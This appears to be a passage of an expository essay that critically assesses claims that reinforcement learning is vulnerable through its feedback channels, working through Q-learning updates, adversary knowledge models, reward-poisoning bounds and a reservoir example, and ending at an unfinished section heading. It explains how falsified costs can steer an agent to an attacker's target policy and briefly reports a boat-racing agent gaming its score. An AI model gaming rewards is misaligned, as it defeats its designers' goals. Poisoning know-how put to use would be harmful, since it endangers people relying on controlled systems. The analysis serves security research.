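# Why reinforcement learning is vulnerable through its exchange with the environment, and when this matters in critical domains

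## How a reinforcement learner depends on its environment

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, sending actions to its environment and receiving observations and rewards in return. According to a well-known argument, this exchange is the method's weak point because learning needs accurate and consistent feedback, which an adversary can falsify or block. On this view, the result in critical domains can be catastrophic. The standard examples are self-driving vehicles that collide in convoy and drones that terrorists turn into weapons.

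*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) argues roughly that reinforcement learning is vulnerable through its exchange with the environment. Judging this argument requires knowing how a reinforcement learning program learns, which signals it needs, and when.

Engineers use reinforcement learning when they can't specify the right action in advance but can score the outcome. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) lists video games, transport, robotics, network security and critical infrastructure among its uses. Control engineers call the agent the controller and the environment the plant, and they use a cost in place of the reward. This overlap matters because an ordinary networked controller also reads sensors and sends commands, and it also fails when somebody tampers with either.

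### Once round the loop

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together and adjust their speed using sensors and radio messages. For a car in a platoon, for example, the agent is the program that sets the car's speed. The environment is everything outside that program, including the other cars, the road, and the car's own radar and brakes.

At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the distance to the car in front. Its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each observation, selects an action, such as braking or holding speed. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent uses the reward to update its estimates of how good each action is.

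An agent's observations may show only part of the environment's state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many different places, each of which calls for a different action. Sensor noise makes the observations less accurate still. The agent therefore has imperfect information about its surroundings even when nobody is attacking it.

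The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probabilities p(s, s′, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. In the simplest version the agent observes the state exactly, but it knows neither the probabilities nor the cost function. It looks for the policy with the lowest expected value of

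c₀ + βc₁ + β²c₂ + β³c₃ + …

where c₀ is the cost of the present step, c₁ that of the next, and so on. Some authors write costs to minimise and others rewards to maximise. Only the sign changes.

The discount factor determines how far ahead the agent looks. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule of thumb that a factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds, and a factor of 0.99 gives about ten.

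### One update in numbers

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the equation

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + β × Σ p(s, s′, a) × min Q(s′, b)

in which the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and the minimum over all actions b. Anyone who had the full table of Q-values would have the best policy too: in every state, take the action with the lowest entry. Q-learning is a method for estimating the table from experience alone. After each step the agent changes one entry:

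new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [c + β × min Q(s′, b) − old Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, c is the cost it received and s′ is the state it reached. The minimum is the lowest current estimate among the actions b available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the cost just received plus the discounted estimate of future cost. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

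Suppose the car is too close to the one ahead. The agent's current estimates are 5 for braking and 8 for holding speed, with β = 0.9 and α = 0.2. It usually takes the action with the lower estimate, but it occasionally tries another at random, because otherwise it might never learn that a neglected action was better. This time it holds speed. The cost is 10, and the gap is still short, so the lowest estimate in the new state is again 5. The fresh estimate for holding speed is 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, which raises the stored entry from 8 to 8 + 0.2 × (14.5 − 8) = 9.3 and makes the action look worse than before.

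If an adversary replaces that cost of 10 with 0, the fresh estimate is 4.5 and the new entry is 7.3, so holding speed looks better. Suppose this keeps happening while the estimate for braking stays at 5. The agent applies the update rule correctly each time, but the ninth false cost brings the entry for holding speed down to 4.97, below the estimate for braking. The policy then changes, and the agent holds its speed when it is too close to the car ahead.

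The damage can also spread beyond one state. Each update uses the lowest estimate in the next state, so a false value for short gaps distorts the estimates for all the states that lead to short gaps. In their 2020 chapter, Huang and Zhu make the general point that the effects of an attack on one step can accumulate over the learning that follows.

### No answer key

Most machine learning is supervised, meaning that a program trains on a collection of examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs labeled with what they show. An adversary can corrupt the labels, but the collection doesn't change during training, and a person can check a suspect label by looking at the photograph.

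When a reinforcement learner learns by acting, its actions determine what data it gets next, so it has no fixed dataset. If a few false penalties discourage an agent from braking, it will seldom brake, and so will seldom collect the experience that would correct this behavior. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, noting that disturbances in reinforcement learning compound along the sequence of states the agent passes through.

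The agent also has nothing to check a reward against, because the reward defines its task. Huang and Zhu describe an agent that Clark and Amodei trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. It circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets and collecting a high score, and lost every race. This happened without an adversary, because the agent maximised its score and the score was a poor measure of winning. People watching the boat can see that something is wrong, but the learning rule contains no separate measure of performance, so an outside one is worth having.

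### The three signals, false or missing

An agent and its environment exchange three signals: the reward, the observation and the action. An adversary can falsify any of these signals by replacing its true value, or jam it so that it never arrives.

The reward's exposure to attack depends on its source, and Huang and Zhu distinguish two cases. If the agent computes the reward from its observations, a false observation produces a false reward. In their example, the reward depends on the distance to a destination as measured by GPS, so an adversary who fakes the GPS signal corrupts both the observation and the reward. If a remote supervisor sends the reward, an adversary can falsify it while every observation stays accurate. A designer who has the agent compute its own reward therefore removes one channel of attack, but makes the reward exactly as trustworthy as the sensors.

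Missing rewards harm a learner in a different way. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents whose rewards are sometimes hidden because a human supervisor has gone home or an instrument has failed. They point out that the task has not changed, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. But if even one reward stays hidden permanently, no method can guarantee the best policy, because the agent cannot learn whether to seek or avoid an action whose reward it never sees.

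How a learner responds to a reward it can never see depends on its algorithm. A learner that is optimistic about the unknown keeps returning to the hidden reward for ever, seeking information it never gets. Kazemipour and colleagues propose an algorithm that explores for a while and then assumes the worst about rewards it still cannot see. In their illustration, the agent can go left, up or right. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which, so it chooses the gold. This is sensible, but an adversary could steer such an agent away from an action, or draw an optimistic agent towards it, just by blocking the reward for that action. Their paper deals with rewards hidden by absence or malfunction, not by attack, and assumes that any reward which does arrive is true.

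Carelessly written software can also turn a missing reward into a false one. If a program records a zero whenever a cost message is blocked, and costs are never negative, each blocked message is given the best possible score. In the example above, jamming the cost channel would have been as effective for the adversary as falsifying the costs.

A false observation leads the agent to choose an action suited to a state it is not in. Huang and colleagues describe the attack as a map from each true state to a probability distribution over the states the agent will observe instead. Mathematically, this is much like ordinary sensor noise, except that an adversary has designed it. If an adversary jams the observation, the agent must act without knowing the current state. Their example is a laser that blinds a self-driving car's cameras. A delayed observation causes a milder form of this problem.

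An adversary can interfere with an action after the agent chooses it but before the actuator carries it out. If the adversary changes a command to brake into one to accelerate, the car speeds up and the agent attributes the result to braking. During training, the agent therefore learns the wrong effects of its actions. If the adversary jams the command, the result depends on what the actuator does without one. It might repeat the last command or do nothing, and the agent again attributes the result to the action it chose.

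An adversary can also change the environment itself, for instance by moving obstacles on a road, without tampering with any of the three signals. The agent's observations are still accurate, but it learns or acts in conditions the adversary has arranged.

Researchers have studied some of these possibilities more than others. In 2021 Huang and colleagues found that most work concerned false rewards, with little on observations or actions and hardly anything on jamming, although denial-of-service attacks, which include jamming, are the most common attacks on networked systems. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on agents built from neural networks, reports that most attacks target the state and relatively few target the reward or the action. These findings differ partly because the later survey counts tampering with the environment and the training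 data as attacks on the state.

### Training, execution and stored data

The effect of an attack depends on when it happens as much as on which signal it hits. Huang and colleagues divide a learned controller's life into training, when the agent improves its policy in the real environment or a simulator; testing, when engineers measure the result; and execution, when the controller applies the policy. Tampering during training can produce a bad policy, and tampering during testing can make a bad policy look good. They note that tampering during execution resembles an attack on any control system that receives measurements and sends commands in real time.

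That resemblance is closest when the policy is frozen, meaning that it no longer changes once it is in service. A frozen policy still turns observations into actions, so a false sensor reading or an altered command can still cause a crash. Falsifying the reward achieves nothing unless some other part of the system uses it, because the policy is no longer updated. A frozen policy therefore has the same exposure as a hand-designed controller with the same sensors and radio, plus the risk that it may respond badly to inputs unlike those it met in training. This added risk can be serious. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* recounts early experiments which found that learned policies can be highly sensitive to small changes in their inputs.

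A policy that keeps learning in service also leaves the reward channel open to attack, and the effects can last after the adversary loses access. How long they last depends partly on whether the attack made an action seem better or worse than it is. In the platoon example, the false costs lowered the estimated cost of holding speed to 4.97. If the attack stops there, the agent holds speed once more, receives the true cost of 10, and raises its estimate to 6.87, which is enough to make braking the preferred action again. The agent therefore takes one more dangerous step before it corrects the error. Had the adversary instead raised the estimated cost of braking, the agent would seldom have braked and would have been slow to discover the error. Recovery also depends on the step size α, which agents usually shrink as they learn so that the estimates settle. A small α makes late corrections slow.

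Freezing the value table prevents later false rewards from changing it, but it also makes any false values already in it permanent.

Engineers can also choose where the training data comes from. An online learner collects experience by acting and updates as it goes, so its training depends on live channels, which an adversary can jam or fake as on any network. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning a near-optimal policy from previously collected data. An offline learner can tolerate late signals because training starts only after the data is in. Its characteristic risk is poisoning, in which an adversary edits the stored records before training begins. Engineers can audit a stored dataset in ways they cannot audit a live stream, but the agent cannot retry an action to check whether the recorded reward was right.

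Many online learners fall in between. They store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, so one false reward can affect many updates.

### Describing an adversary

A claim that an adversary can falsify the feedback is incomplete without stating what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, specify all three before proving any results, and the results of later papers depend heavily on how these are specified.

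An adversary may want to drive the agent's true total cost as high as possible, or to make the agent learn a particular way of behaving, called a target policy. In both cases, Huang and Zhu subtract a penalty for the attack itself, such as the number of signals falsified or the distance between the false costs and the true ones. An adversary might also want only to stop the agent from settling on any policy.

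An adversary's power depends on how it can change costs. It may be able to change them only by a bounded amount, only in certain states, or only by flipping their sign.

For knowledge, Huang and Zhu define four grades:

| Adversary | What the adversary knows at a given time |
|---|---|
| Omniscient | The transition probabilities, the true cost of every action in every state, and all states and actions so far |
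| Peer | What the agent knows: the states, actions and true costs so far |
| Ignorant | Only the past cost signals, without the states or actions they belong to |
| Blind | Nothing |

A peer has seen only the costs that actually occurred, while an omniscient adversary also knows the costs of actions the agent never tried and can work out in advance what the agent will learn from a given set of false signals.

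An adversary with less knowledge cannot steer the agent precisely but can still do harm. Huang and Zhu pay particular attention to consistent falsification, in which the same state and action always produce the same false cost. They call it stealthy and consider it hard to detect. If the true costs are consistent, an adversary can meet this definition by reversing the sign of every cost, which requires no knowledge of cars or roads. The agent then minimises the reversed costs and learns the worst policy instead of the best. An engineer who checked the log would immediately notice negative costs where there should be none, so "stealthy" here means only that the agent receives no contradictory signals.

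Recent papers more often sort adversaries into white-box and black-box. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies small changes to what the agent observes. Its white-box adversary knows the policy's structure and parameters, the training algorithm and information about the environment. Its black-box adversary has no inside knowledge of the policy but can train a substitute agent in an unattacked copy of the environment. The paper says this setup is easily satisfied in the real world because an attacker can typically see the states, the agent's actions and the rewards, which is roughly the knowledge of a peer. That assumption is fair for a video game that anyone can download, but for a military drone or a water plant it presupposes a break-in that has already largely succeeded.

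## The argument and the sources behind it

Huang and colleagues devote most of their 2021 review to using reinforcement learning to defend computer networks. The argument about its own weakness opens their section on attacks against the learners themselves, and takes up a single paragraph. It has four premises:

1. To learn a good policy, an agent needs accurate and consistent feedback from its environment.
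2. Outside a simulator, an adversary can deny the agent that feedback, by injecting false rewards or by blocking the channel that carries them.
3. The agent then either fails to learn a good policy or learns a "trap" policy, one that the adversary has chosen for it.
4. If the agent works in a critical domain, this failure can lead to a catastrophe.

Huang and colleagues conclude that researchers need to study reinforcement learning under attack, a modest claim that hardly anyone would dispute. The more alarming conclusion, that an adversary can cause a catastrophe by corrupting what an agent learns, requires all four premises to be true of the same system. The adversary must be able to reach a channel that the agent is still learning from, and the agent must control something dangerous with no other safeguard in place.

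### What the premises require

Feedback can be consistent without being accurate. In 2019 Huang and Zhu proved that Q-learning still settles on a fixed set of Q-values when an adversary's false costs are bounded and consistent, though those values may be wrong. An adversary who wants the agent to learn a trap policy therefore has good reason to keep the feedback consistent. If the false costs are inconsistent, the agent is no longer guaranteed to settle on any Q-values, which suits an adversary who only wants to stop it from learning.

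Accuracy is also a matter of degree. Real sensors are noisy, and the 2019 paper includes a proof that a small change in the costs can shift the Q-values only by a limited amount. An agent can therefore learn a good policy from somewhat inaccurate feedback, so the first premise is too strong. The argument requires only that sufficiently large or well-aimed errors ruin what the agent learns.

A bad policy also has to be deployed before it can hurt anyone. Huang and colleagues themselves say that a policy is deployed only if it performs well enough in testing. A platoon controller that had learned to hold its speed when the gap was too short would fail any competent test. To cause an accident on the road, the adversary would have to corrupt the test as well, plant behaviour that the test does not trigger, or attack an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Huang and colleagues mention none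 of these conditions in the paragraph that contains the argument.

### Three versions in three years

Yunhan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, who wrote the 2021 review with a third author, had made the argument twice before, and it changed over the three versions.

Huang and Zhu's 2019 paper starts from a man-in-the-middle attack and has no premise about accurate and consistent feedback. In such an attack, an adversary gets between two parties and alters or holds back their messages. The adversary can delay, obscure or manipulate the observations a controller needs to make decisions. The paper then gives the colliding platoon and the weaponised drone as examples of the threat.

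The feedback premise appears in the 2020 chapter in almost the same words as in the 2021 review. In the chapter, Huang and Zhu use the two examples for a new purpose, to illustrate what happens when a learning algorithm fails under attack. The sentence about hijacked drones is the same as in 2019 except that the drones are now "equipped with RL techniques", which makes the hijacking an example of reinforcement learning going wrong.

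The chapter lists two requirements besides good feedback. The agent's commands must reach the environment precisely and on time, and where several agents learn together, the others must be reliable. The 2021 review mentions only feedback in its version of the argument, although it discusses altered commands a few pages later.

The citations are the weakest part of this history. For platoons, all three texts cite Behzadan and Munir's *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), item 113 in the 2021 reference list. For drones, the 2019 paper cites nothing. The 2020 chapter cites the 2019 paper and Xu and Zhu's *A cyber-physical game framework for secure and resilient multi-agent autonomous systems* (2015). The 2021 review drops Xu and Zhu and cites only the 2019 paper (item 114), so its drone claim traces back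 to a sentence with no source.

### The experiment behind the platoon example

Behzadan and Munir wanted a harder test for the software that keeps self-driving cars from colliding; they were not studying platoons. Many existing tests place obstacles at random or follow prepared scenarios, so they can miss the rare situations in which a system fails. Behzadan and Munir proposed using reinforcement learning to find those situations, by training a rival car to cause collisions.

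The experiment took place in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The rival shared the track with the car under test and a group of the simulator's standard computer drivers. At each step, the rival lost reward equal to its distance from its target and gained 200 if it had hit the target, so it learned to close in and ram.

Behzadan and Munir trained the rival against two targets. One followed a policy learned through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. The other, a driver program called Olethros, used model-predictive control. This kind of controller repeatedly uses a model of the vehicle to calculate the best course over the next short stretch, and does not have to learn by trial and error.

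Behzadan and Munir report three measures, averaged over 100 runs:

| Measure | Model-predictive driver | Learned driver | Which driver it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes before the rival's attack stopped improving | 470 | 890 | Learned |
| Simulated seconds before a collision | 22.44 | 51.31 | Learned |
| Rival's total reward | 13,900 | 15,400 | Model-predictive |

The learned driver lasted more than twice as long before the rival hit it, and the rival needed nearly twice as much training to learn to hit it. Behzadan and Munir therefore call the learned driver more resilient, but the rival also collected more reward against it, which they take as a sign of weaker robustness.

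The reward formula suggests why the measures disagree. The reward for a single step is at most 200, so a total of 15,400 requires at least 77 steps with a collision reward. The total must therefore reflect what happens after the first impact, such as repeated or continuing contact, whereas the time to collision stops at the first impact. The first impact is probably the one that matters for a passenger, which favours the learned driver. Still, the paper compares only one learned driver with one conventional driver in a racing game, and it gives averages without any measure of their spread, so it does not show that learned drivers are safer in general.

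The experiment fails to support the claim about platoons on almost every point. The cars were racing rather than driving in a coordinated line. Nobody falsified any measurements. The rival was really there, and the learned driver's inputs included its true distance from its opponents. The attacker's program was the one learning. The learned driver had already finished its training, so the attack did not corrupt anything it learned.

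Behzadan and Munir's motivating example is the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which warns airliners that are on course to collide and does not use reinforcement learning. They note that the system met American aviation regulators' strict requirements before airlines adopted it widely, and that later research found it highly unreliable in crowded airspace. Its manoeuvres could even lead aircraft into positions where a collision was unavoidable. The system failed because it encountered conditions that its designers had not tested.

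In the 2021 review, Huang and colleagues also cite Behzadan and Munir's benchmark as showing that an attacker can steer a learned car off its path by rearranging obstacles on the road. The benchmark paper lists control of the target's path as one of three aims an attacker might have, but its experiment tested only direct collision. A nearly identical sentence about obstacles appears in an earlier survey, *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018). That survey also describes the car whose cameras an attacker blinds with lasers and the car that learns from faked GPS positions, both of which Huang and Zhu used again in 2020 and 2021. These are hypothetical cases that work well to explain a kind of attack, but repeating them adds no evidence.

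### The drone example

Xu and Zhu's work is the only source besides Huang and Zhu's own paper that any of the three versions cites for the drone example. Quanyan Zhu co-wrote both. Xu and Zhu describe a man-in-the-middle attack on autonomous vehicles that communicate over public networks. The attacker gains control of the system and uses it for "collision and suicidal attacks", which closely resembles Huang and Zhu's scene.

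Xu and Zhu propose a defence that combines a game-theory model of the contest between attacker and defender, which guides the cyber defence, with model-predictive control, the method that the Olethros driver used in the racing simulator. They illustrate the design with two case studies of unmanned aircraft. They do not mention reinforcement learning in their abstract. The paper supports the claim that an attacker who gets into the communication link could crash a drone on purpose, but not the claim that reinforcement learning makes this possible or easier.

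### The same attacks without a learner

Suppose engineers replaced the learning program in each example with a controller they had written by hand. In the platoon, an adversary gives a car a false measurement of the gap ahead, forty metres instead of ten. A hand-written controller that relies on this figure speeds up, and so does a learned one. The false measurement can make the cars collide even if neither controller contains a mistake.

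The drone example is an even clearer case. The terrorists command the aircraft to crash, and an attacker whose commands the aircraft obeys does not need to corrupt its policy, whether that policy came from reinforcement learning, a textbook or a human pilot on the ground.

One could rewrite both examples so that learning mattered. An adversary might falsify a platoon's costs during training until its cars preferred short gaps, or reward a drone for approaching crowds until it did so unprompted. These would be real trap policies, but they would be much harder to produce, because the adversary would need access to the training over a long period and a way to get the result past testing. Huang and Zhu describe different events, in which somebody manipulates the measurements or seizes the controls.

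Huang and colleagues nearly concede the point when they write, a page after the examples, that an agent learning in real time faces jamming, spoofing and data injection "that all networked systems might suffer".

### How the authors could reply

The authors' best reply is that they meant the examples only to show what is at stake, and that the argument rests on their theorems. This is largely fair. The examples take up only a sentence or two in each text, while the body of the 2019 paper consists largely of proofs about how false costs affect Q-learning. Those proofs don't depend on the platoon and drone examples in the introduction.

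The 2019 paper also contains a much better example. Huang and Zhu model a hydroelectric reservoir in which an agent learns when to open a valve. With true costs, it learns to open the valve when the water is at its highest level. An adversary who falsifies the costs can make it learn to keep the valve shut at that level, so that the reservoir overflows. Because the attack corrupts what the agent learns, the dangerous policy would remain in place even if an operator later secured the cost channel. The model is a toy, with three water levels and invented costs, but it illustrates their argument.

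Huang and colleagues can also rely on a narrower claim from early in the review, that adding reinforcement learning to a system enlarges its attack surface, the set of points where an adversary can get in. Any controller has sensors and commands to protect, and a learner in training adds a reward signal and often a store of past experience. This claim doesn't depend on either example, and it is hard to dispute for any agent that is still learning.

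In their survey, Behzadan and Munir add a reason why an attack on a learner may be hard to notice. A standard defence against poisoning in supervised learning is to look for a shift in the training data, but a reinforcement learner constantly shifts its own data because it explores and its policy keeps changing. Many trained agents also keep some randomness in their actions, so an odd action is weak evidence of an attack.

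The theorems show what follows if an adversary can write to the cost channel, but they cannot show that real adversaries have this access, or that people put agents that learn from such channels in charge of dangerous machinery. The platoon and drone examples were the argument's only link to actual critical domains, and neither is strong enough to establish that link.

### What later surveys add

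In 2021 Huang and colleagues complained that researchers had largely neglected sensing, actuators and jamming. This understated the existing work on sensing. Three years earlier, Behzadan and Munir had tabulated the attack literature and found six papers on false observations and one on false rewards. The two groups were probably reading different literatures. Many of the papers on false observations came from researchers who study how neural networks fail, whereas Huang and colleagues approached the subject from control theory and network security.

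The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows how the field has changed since. Of the 24 papers in its summary table, fourteen involve the state, eight the reward, six the action and four the model itself, with some papers counted more than once. The action and reward counts slightly overstate the relevant work. Two of the six action papers are about copying a policy by watching it act rather than altering its commands, and one of the eight reward papers is about a method for speeding up learning.

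There is now plenty of work on sensing and some on altered commands, but very little on jamming, which still has no category of its own. The nearest entry is an attack by Sarkar and colleagues that delays rewards or withholds some of them. According to the survey, random delays and omissions were enough to reduce an agent playing Atari video games to nearly random play. The result is striking because the attack needs no false values, and it supports the criticism in the 2021 review that researchers had neglected the subject.

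Counts like these measure what researchers have chosen to study, not which attacks are easiest or how often anyone carries them out. The settings in the survey's table are mostly video games, small grid worlds and standard physics simulators, with a few driving tasks, one text-generation task, and no platoons or drones.

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, cover more than 50 papers and ask how far the attacks apply to self-driving cars. They also open with the example of an attacker making a car crash or cause a traffic jam, but cite no specific incident or experiment to support it. More usefully, they explain that most of the attacks are modelled on older ones against classifiers, the programs that sort images or emails into categories, and that researchers have so far tried only some of those older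 attacks on reinforcement learners.

This points to a different weak spot from the one Huang and colleagues identify. A deep reinforcement learner's policy is a neural network that turns an observation into an action, much as a classifier turns a picture into a label. Behzadan and Munir's survey explains that researchers expected such policies to share classifiers' sensitivity to tiny, carefully chosen changes in their input, and experiments confirmed that they do. This kind of attack exploits the network, so it should work equally well on a driving network that learned by imitating human drivers and never received a reward. Much of the research on the security of reinforcement learning is therefore evidence about neural networks, and only the work on false rewards and tampered training directly tests the claim that learning from feedback is the weak point.

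## Proofs about false rewards and tampered training

Huang and Zhu's proof that Q-learning still converges under bounded, consistent falsification treats the falsified problem as another Markov decision process. The agent receives the false cost c̃(s, a) whenever it takes action a in state s, so its experience is exactly what it would be in a process with the same transitions and c̃ as the true cost. Q-learning converges to the correct values for any such process if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate. The agent therefore learns the correct values for the adversary's costs instead of the original ones.

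### Averages matter more than consistency

Learning also requires less consistent feedback than the argument assumes. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) allows uncorrupted rewards to vary at random between visits, provided that they are right on average and have finite variance. Suppose a true cost of 10 arrives as 4 half the time and as 16 the other half. This noise slows learning, but the agent still learns the right Q-value because a small step size makes each stored entry an average over many visits, so the errors cancel.

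An adversary can also exploit the reliance on averages. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) considers an adversary who can replace rewards only occasionally, at random moments, but with any number. The paper proves that ordinary Q-learning then converges to the values implied by the shifted average rewards. In its example, going left earns a reward d and going right loses d. If d = 1 and the adversary replaces one signal in a hundred, using −299 for left and +299 for right, then left averages −2 and right averages +2, so the agent goes right. The error has no upper limit, because the adversary can offset less frequent corruption with larger false rewards.

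To keep the estimates from settling, an adversary that alternates between two false costs has to hold each one for longer than the last. The agent averages the costs, so rapid switching achieves little, and the average moves more slowly as the step size shrinks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) prove in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that if no reward is ever wrong by more than Δ, the Q-values eventually stay within Δ/(1 − β) of their true values, whatever pattern the false rewards follow.

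### How far false costs can move the values

The same limit applies to consistent falsification, and its derivation takes only a few lines. Let δ be the largest change the adversary makes to any cost, and let D be the largest error that results anywhere in the table of Q-values. A Q-value has two parts. The cost of the present step is wrong by at most δ. The rest is β times an average of the lowest values in the possible next states. If no entry is wrong by more than D, no lowest entry is either, so this part is wrong by at most βD. Hence D ≤ δ + βD, or

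D ≤ δ / (1 − β)

The factor 1/(1 − β) arises because an error of δ in the cost at every step, discounted by β per step, adds up to δ(1 + β + β² + …) = δ/(1 − β). The factor is 5 when β = 0.8 and 100 when β = 0.99. In their 2020 chapter, Huang and Zhu prove a similar bound for temporal-difference learning, a method that estimates the cost of following a fixed policy.

A large error in the Q-values can leave the agent's policy unchanged. An adversary who adds δ to every cost raises every Q-value by the full δ/(1 − β), but the agent chooses as before because every action looks worse by the same amount. To change the policy, the adversary must reverse the order of two actions' Q-values in some state. If the target action's Q-value exceeds the best action's by g, at least one of the two must move by g/2 or more. By the bound, δ must then be at least (1 − β)g/2. Huang and Zhu call the set of costs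 closer than this to the true costs the robust region for that target policy, and the agent cannot learn the target policy from false costs inside it.

Leaving the robust region does not guarantee success, so Huang and Zhu also give an exact condition. Let V†(s) be the total discounted false cost of following the target policy from state s onwards. The agent learns the target policy if and only if

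c̃(s, a) + β × Σ p(s, s′, a) × V†(s′) > V†(s)

for every state s and every action a other than the target action. In words, straying from the target policy for a single step must always look more expensive than keeping to it. An adversary who can set every cost freely can always meet this condition by choosing any false costs for the target actions, working out V†, and then making the other actions expensive enough. The calculation requires the transition probabilities, so only an omniscient adversary, in Huang and Zhu's sense, can do it in advance.

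### The reservoir

In Huang and Zhu's reservoir, the valve feeds a turbine, and negative costs are income from electricity. The discount factor is 0.8.

| Water level | Cost, valve shut | Cost, valve open | Q-value, valve shut | Q-value, valve open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 30 | −5 | 8.71 | −26.61 |
| Middle | 6 | −10 | −15.48 | −27.19 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | −19.12 | −15.30 |

If the valve is shut at the maximum level, the water stays there and the reservoir overflows. If the valve is open, the water drops to the middle level with probability 0.7. The best policy keeps the valve open at the maximum and middle levels and shut at the minimum, where the reservoir needs to refill.

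The adversary wants the valve shut when the reservoir is at its maximum level. The Q-values at that level differ by 35.32, and half of that is 17.66. Multiplying by 1 − β gives 3.53, so an adversary who changes each cost by less than 3.53 cannot make the agent let the reservoir overflow.

Huang and Zhu do not calculate how large a change would succeed, but their figures are enough to find out. Suppose the adversary can change every cost by up to ε. The most effective falsification lowers the cost of shutting the valve at the maximum level by ε and raises all the others by ε. An agent that shuts the valve at that level stays there and pays 30 − ε at every step, for a discounted total of 5(30 − ε). An agent that follows the correct policy never takes that action, so its total from the maximum level rises from −26.61 to −26.61 + 5ε. Shutting the valve looks at least as good when

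5(30 − ε) ≤ −26.61 + 5ε

which gives ε ≥ 17.66. The change that suffices is therefore five times the one that the bound rules out.

The gap arises because the agent can choose differently at the next step, for example by opening a valve it has just shut. Most of the future is therefore the same whichever action it takes now. False costs in that shared future move both Q-values in the same direction and do little to reverse their order.

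An adversary with access to fewer costs has to change them by more. These figures also follow from Huang and Zhu's costs and probabilities, though they are not in the paper:

| Costs the adversary falsifies | Falsification needed | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Shutting at maximum falls from 30 to 12.3; every other cost rises by 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Shutting at maximum only | Falls from 30 to below −5.3 | 35.3 |
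| Opening at maximum and at minimum | Rise from −5 to above 101 and from 0 to above 6.3 | 106 |

An adversary who falsifies only the overflow cost has to turn the penalty of 30 into an income slightly higher than the 5 that the turbine earns at that level.

### Whether the effort is tiny

In their 2021 review, Huang and colleagues promise attack models that do significant damage "with only a tiny effort on attacking". But they later restate the bound and conclude from it that a tiny perturbation of the costs cannot change the Q-values much. In the reservoir example, the true costs range from −10 to 30, and the smallest successful attack changes each one by 17.7, or 44% of that range. The phrase "minimum attacking effort" in the review's abstract may explain the confusion, because in optimisation the minimum effort is the least that succeeds, which can be large.

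However, once an adversary can replace a digital message, writing −6 takes no more work than writing 29, so the size of a false number is a poor measure of effort. The bound protects an agent only if something else limits what the adversary can write, such as a filter that discards implausible costs. A filter that accepted only costs between −10 and 30 would stop the false cost of 101 for opening the valve but not a false cost of −6 for an overflow.

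Small changes can also do great harm when a decision is irreversible. Suppose a single choice permanently commits the agent to one of two conditions, which cost 1.0 and 1.1 per step, and let β = 0.99. The Q-values of the two choices differ by 9.9, yet changing each cost by slightly more than 0.05 reverses the decision. The bound is almost exact in this case. The review's claim is right for some problems, though not for its own worked example.

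The designer's choice of costs matters too. When Huang and Zhu set the overflow penalty at 9 instead of 30, the best policy is the same, but the change needed at every cost falls from 17.66 to 7.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewards should leave a wide gap between good and bad actions. This helps only if the adversary's false signals have a fixed maximum size.

### False costs in one state, bad behaviour in another

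Because each Q-value includes future costs, an adversary can change an agent's behaviour in one state by altering costs only in other states. Huang and Zhu show that altering costs at the middle level can make the agent open the valve at the minimum level, where the cost signals are still true. In their example, this happens when the adversary raises the cost of opening the valve at the middle level from −10 to about 1.4. Refilling an empty reservoir is worthwhile only because a fuller one makes money. Once the middle level looks unprofitable, the agent has no reason to store water, so it leaves the valve open at the minimum level.

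Huang and Zhu also give a test for whether an adversary who can falsify costs only in certain states can teach the agent a target policy, whatever the true costs are. The test depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In the reservoir example, falsifying costs at the maximum water level is enough to teach the agent to shut the valve at that level and open it at all others. The adversary reports such a high cost at the maximum level that the agent drains water at lower levels, and reports an even higher cost for opening the valve at the maximum.

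Protecting the cost signals for the most dangerous state therefore does not secure the agent's behaviour in it. With Huang and Zhu's figures, an adversary who cannot change the costs at the maximum level can still make the agent keep the valve shut there. The adversary must make the middle level look so bad that staying full and overflowing for ever, at a total cost of 150, seems better than risking it. The total cost from the middle level onwards must appear to exceed 212, a falsification so large that a check on the range of costs would probably catch it.

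### Poisoning stored rewards

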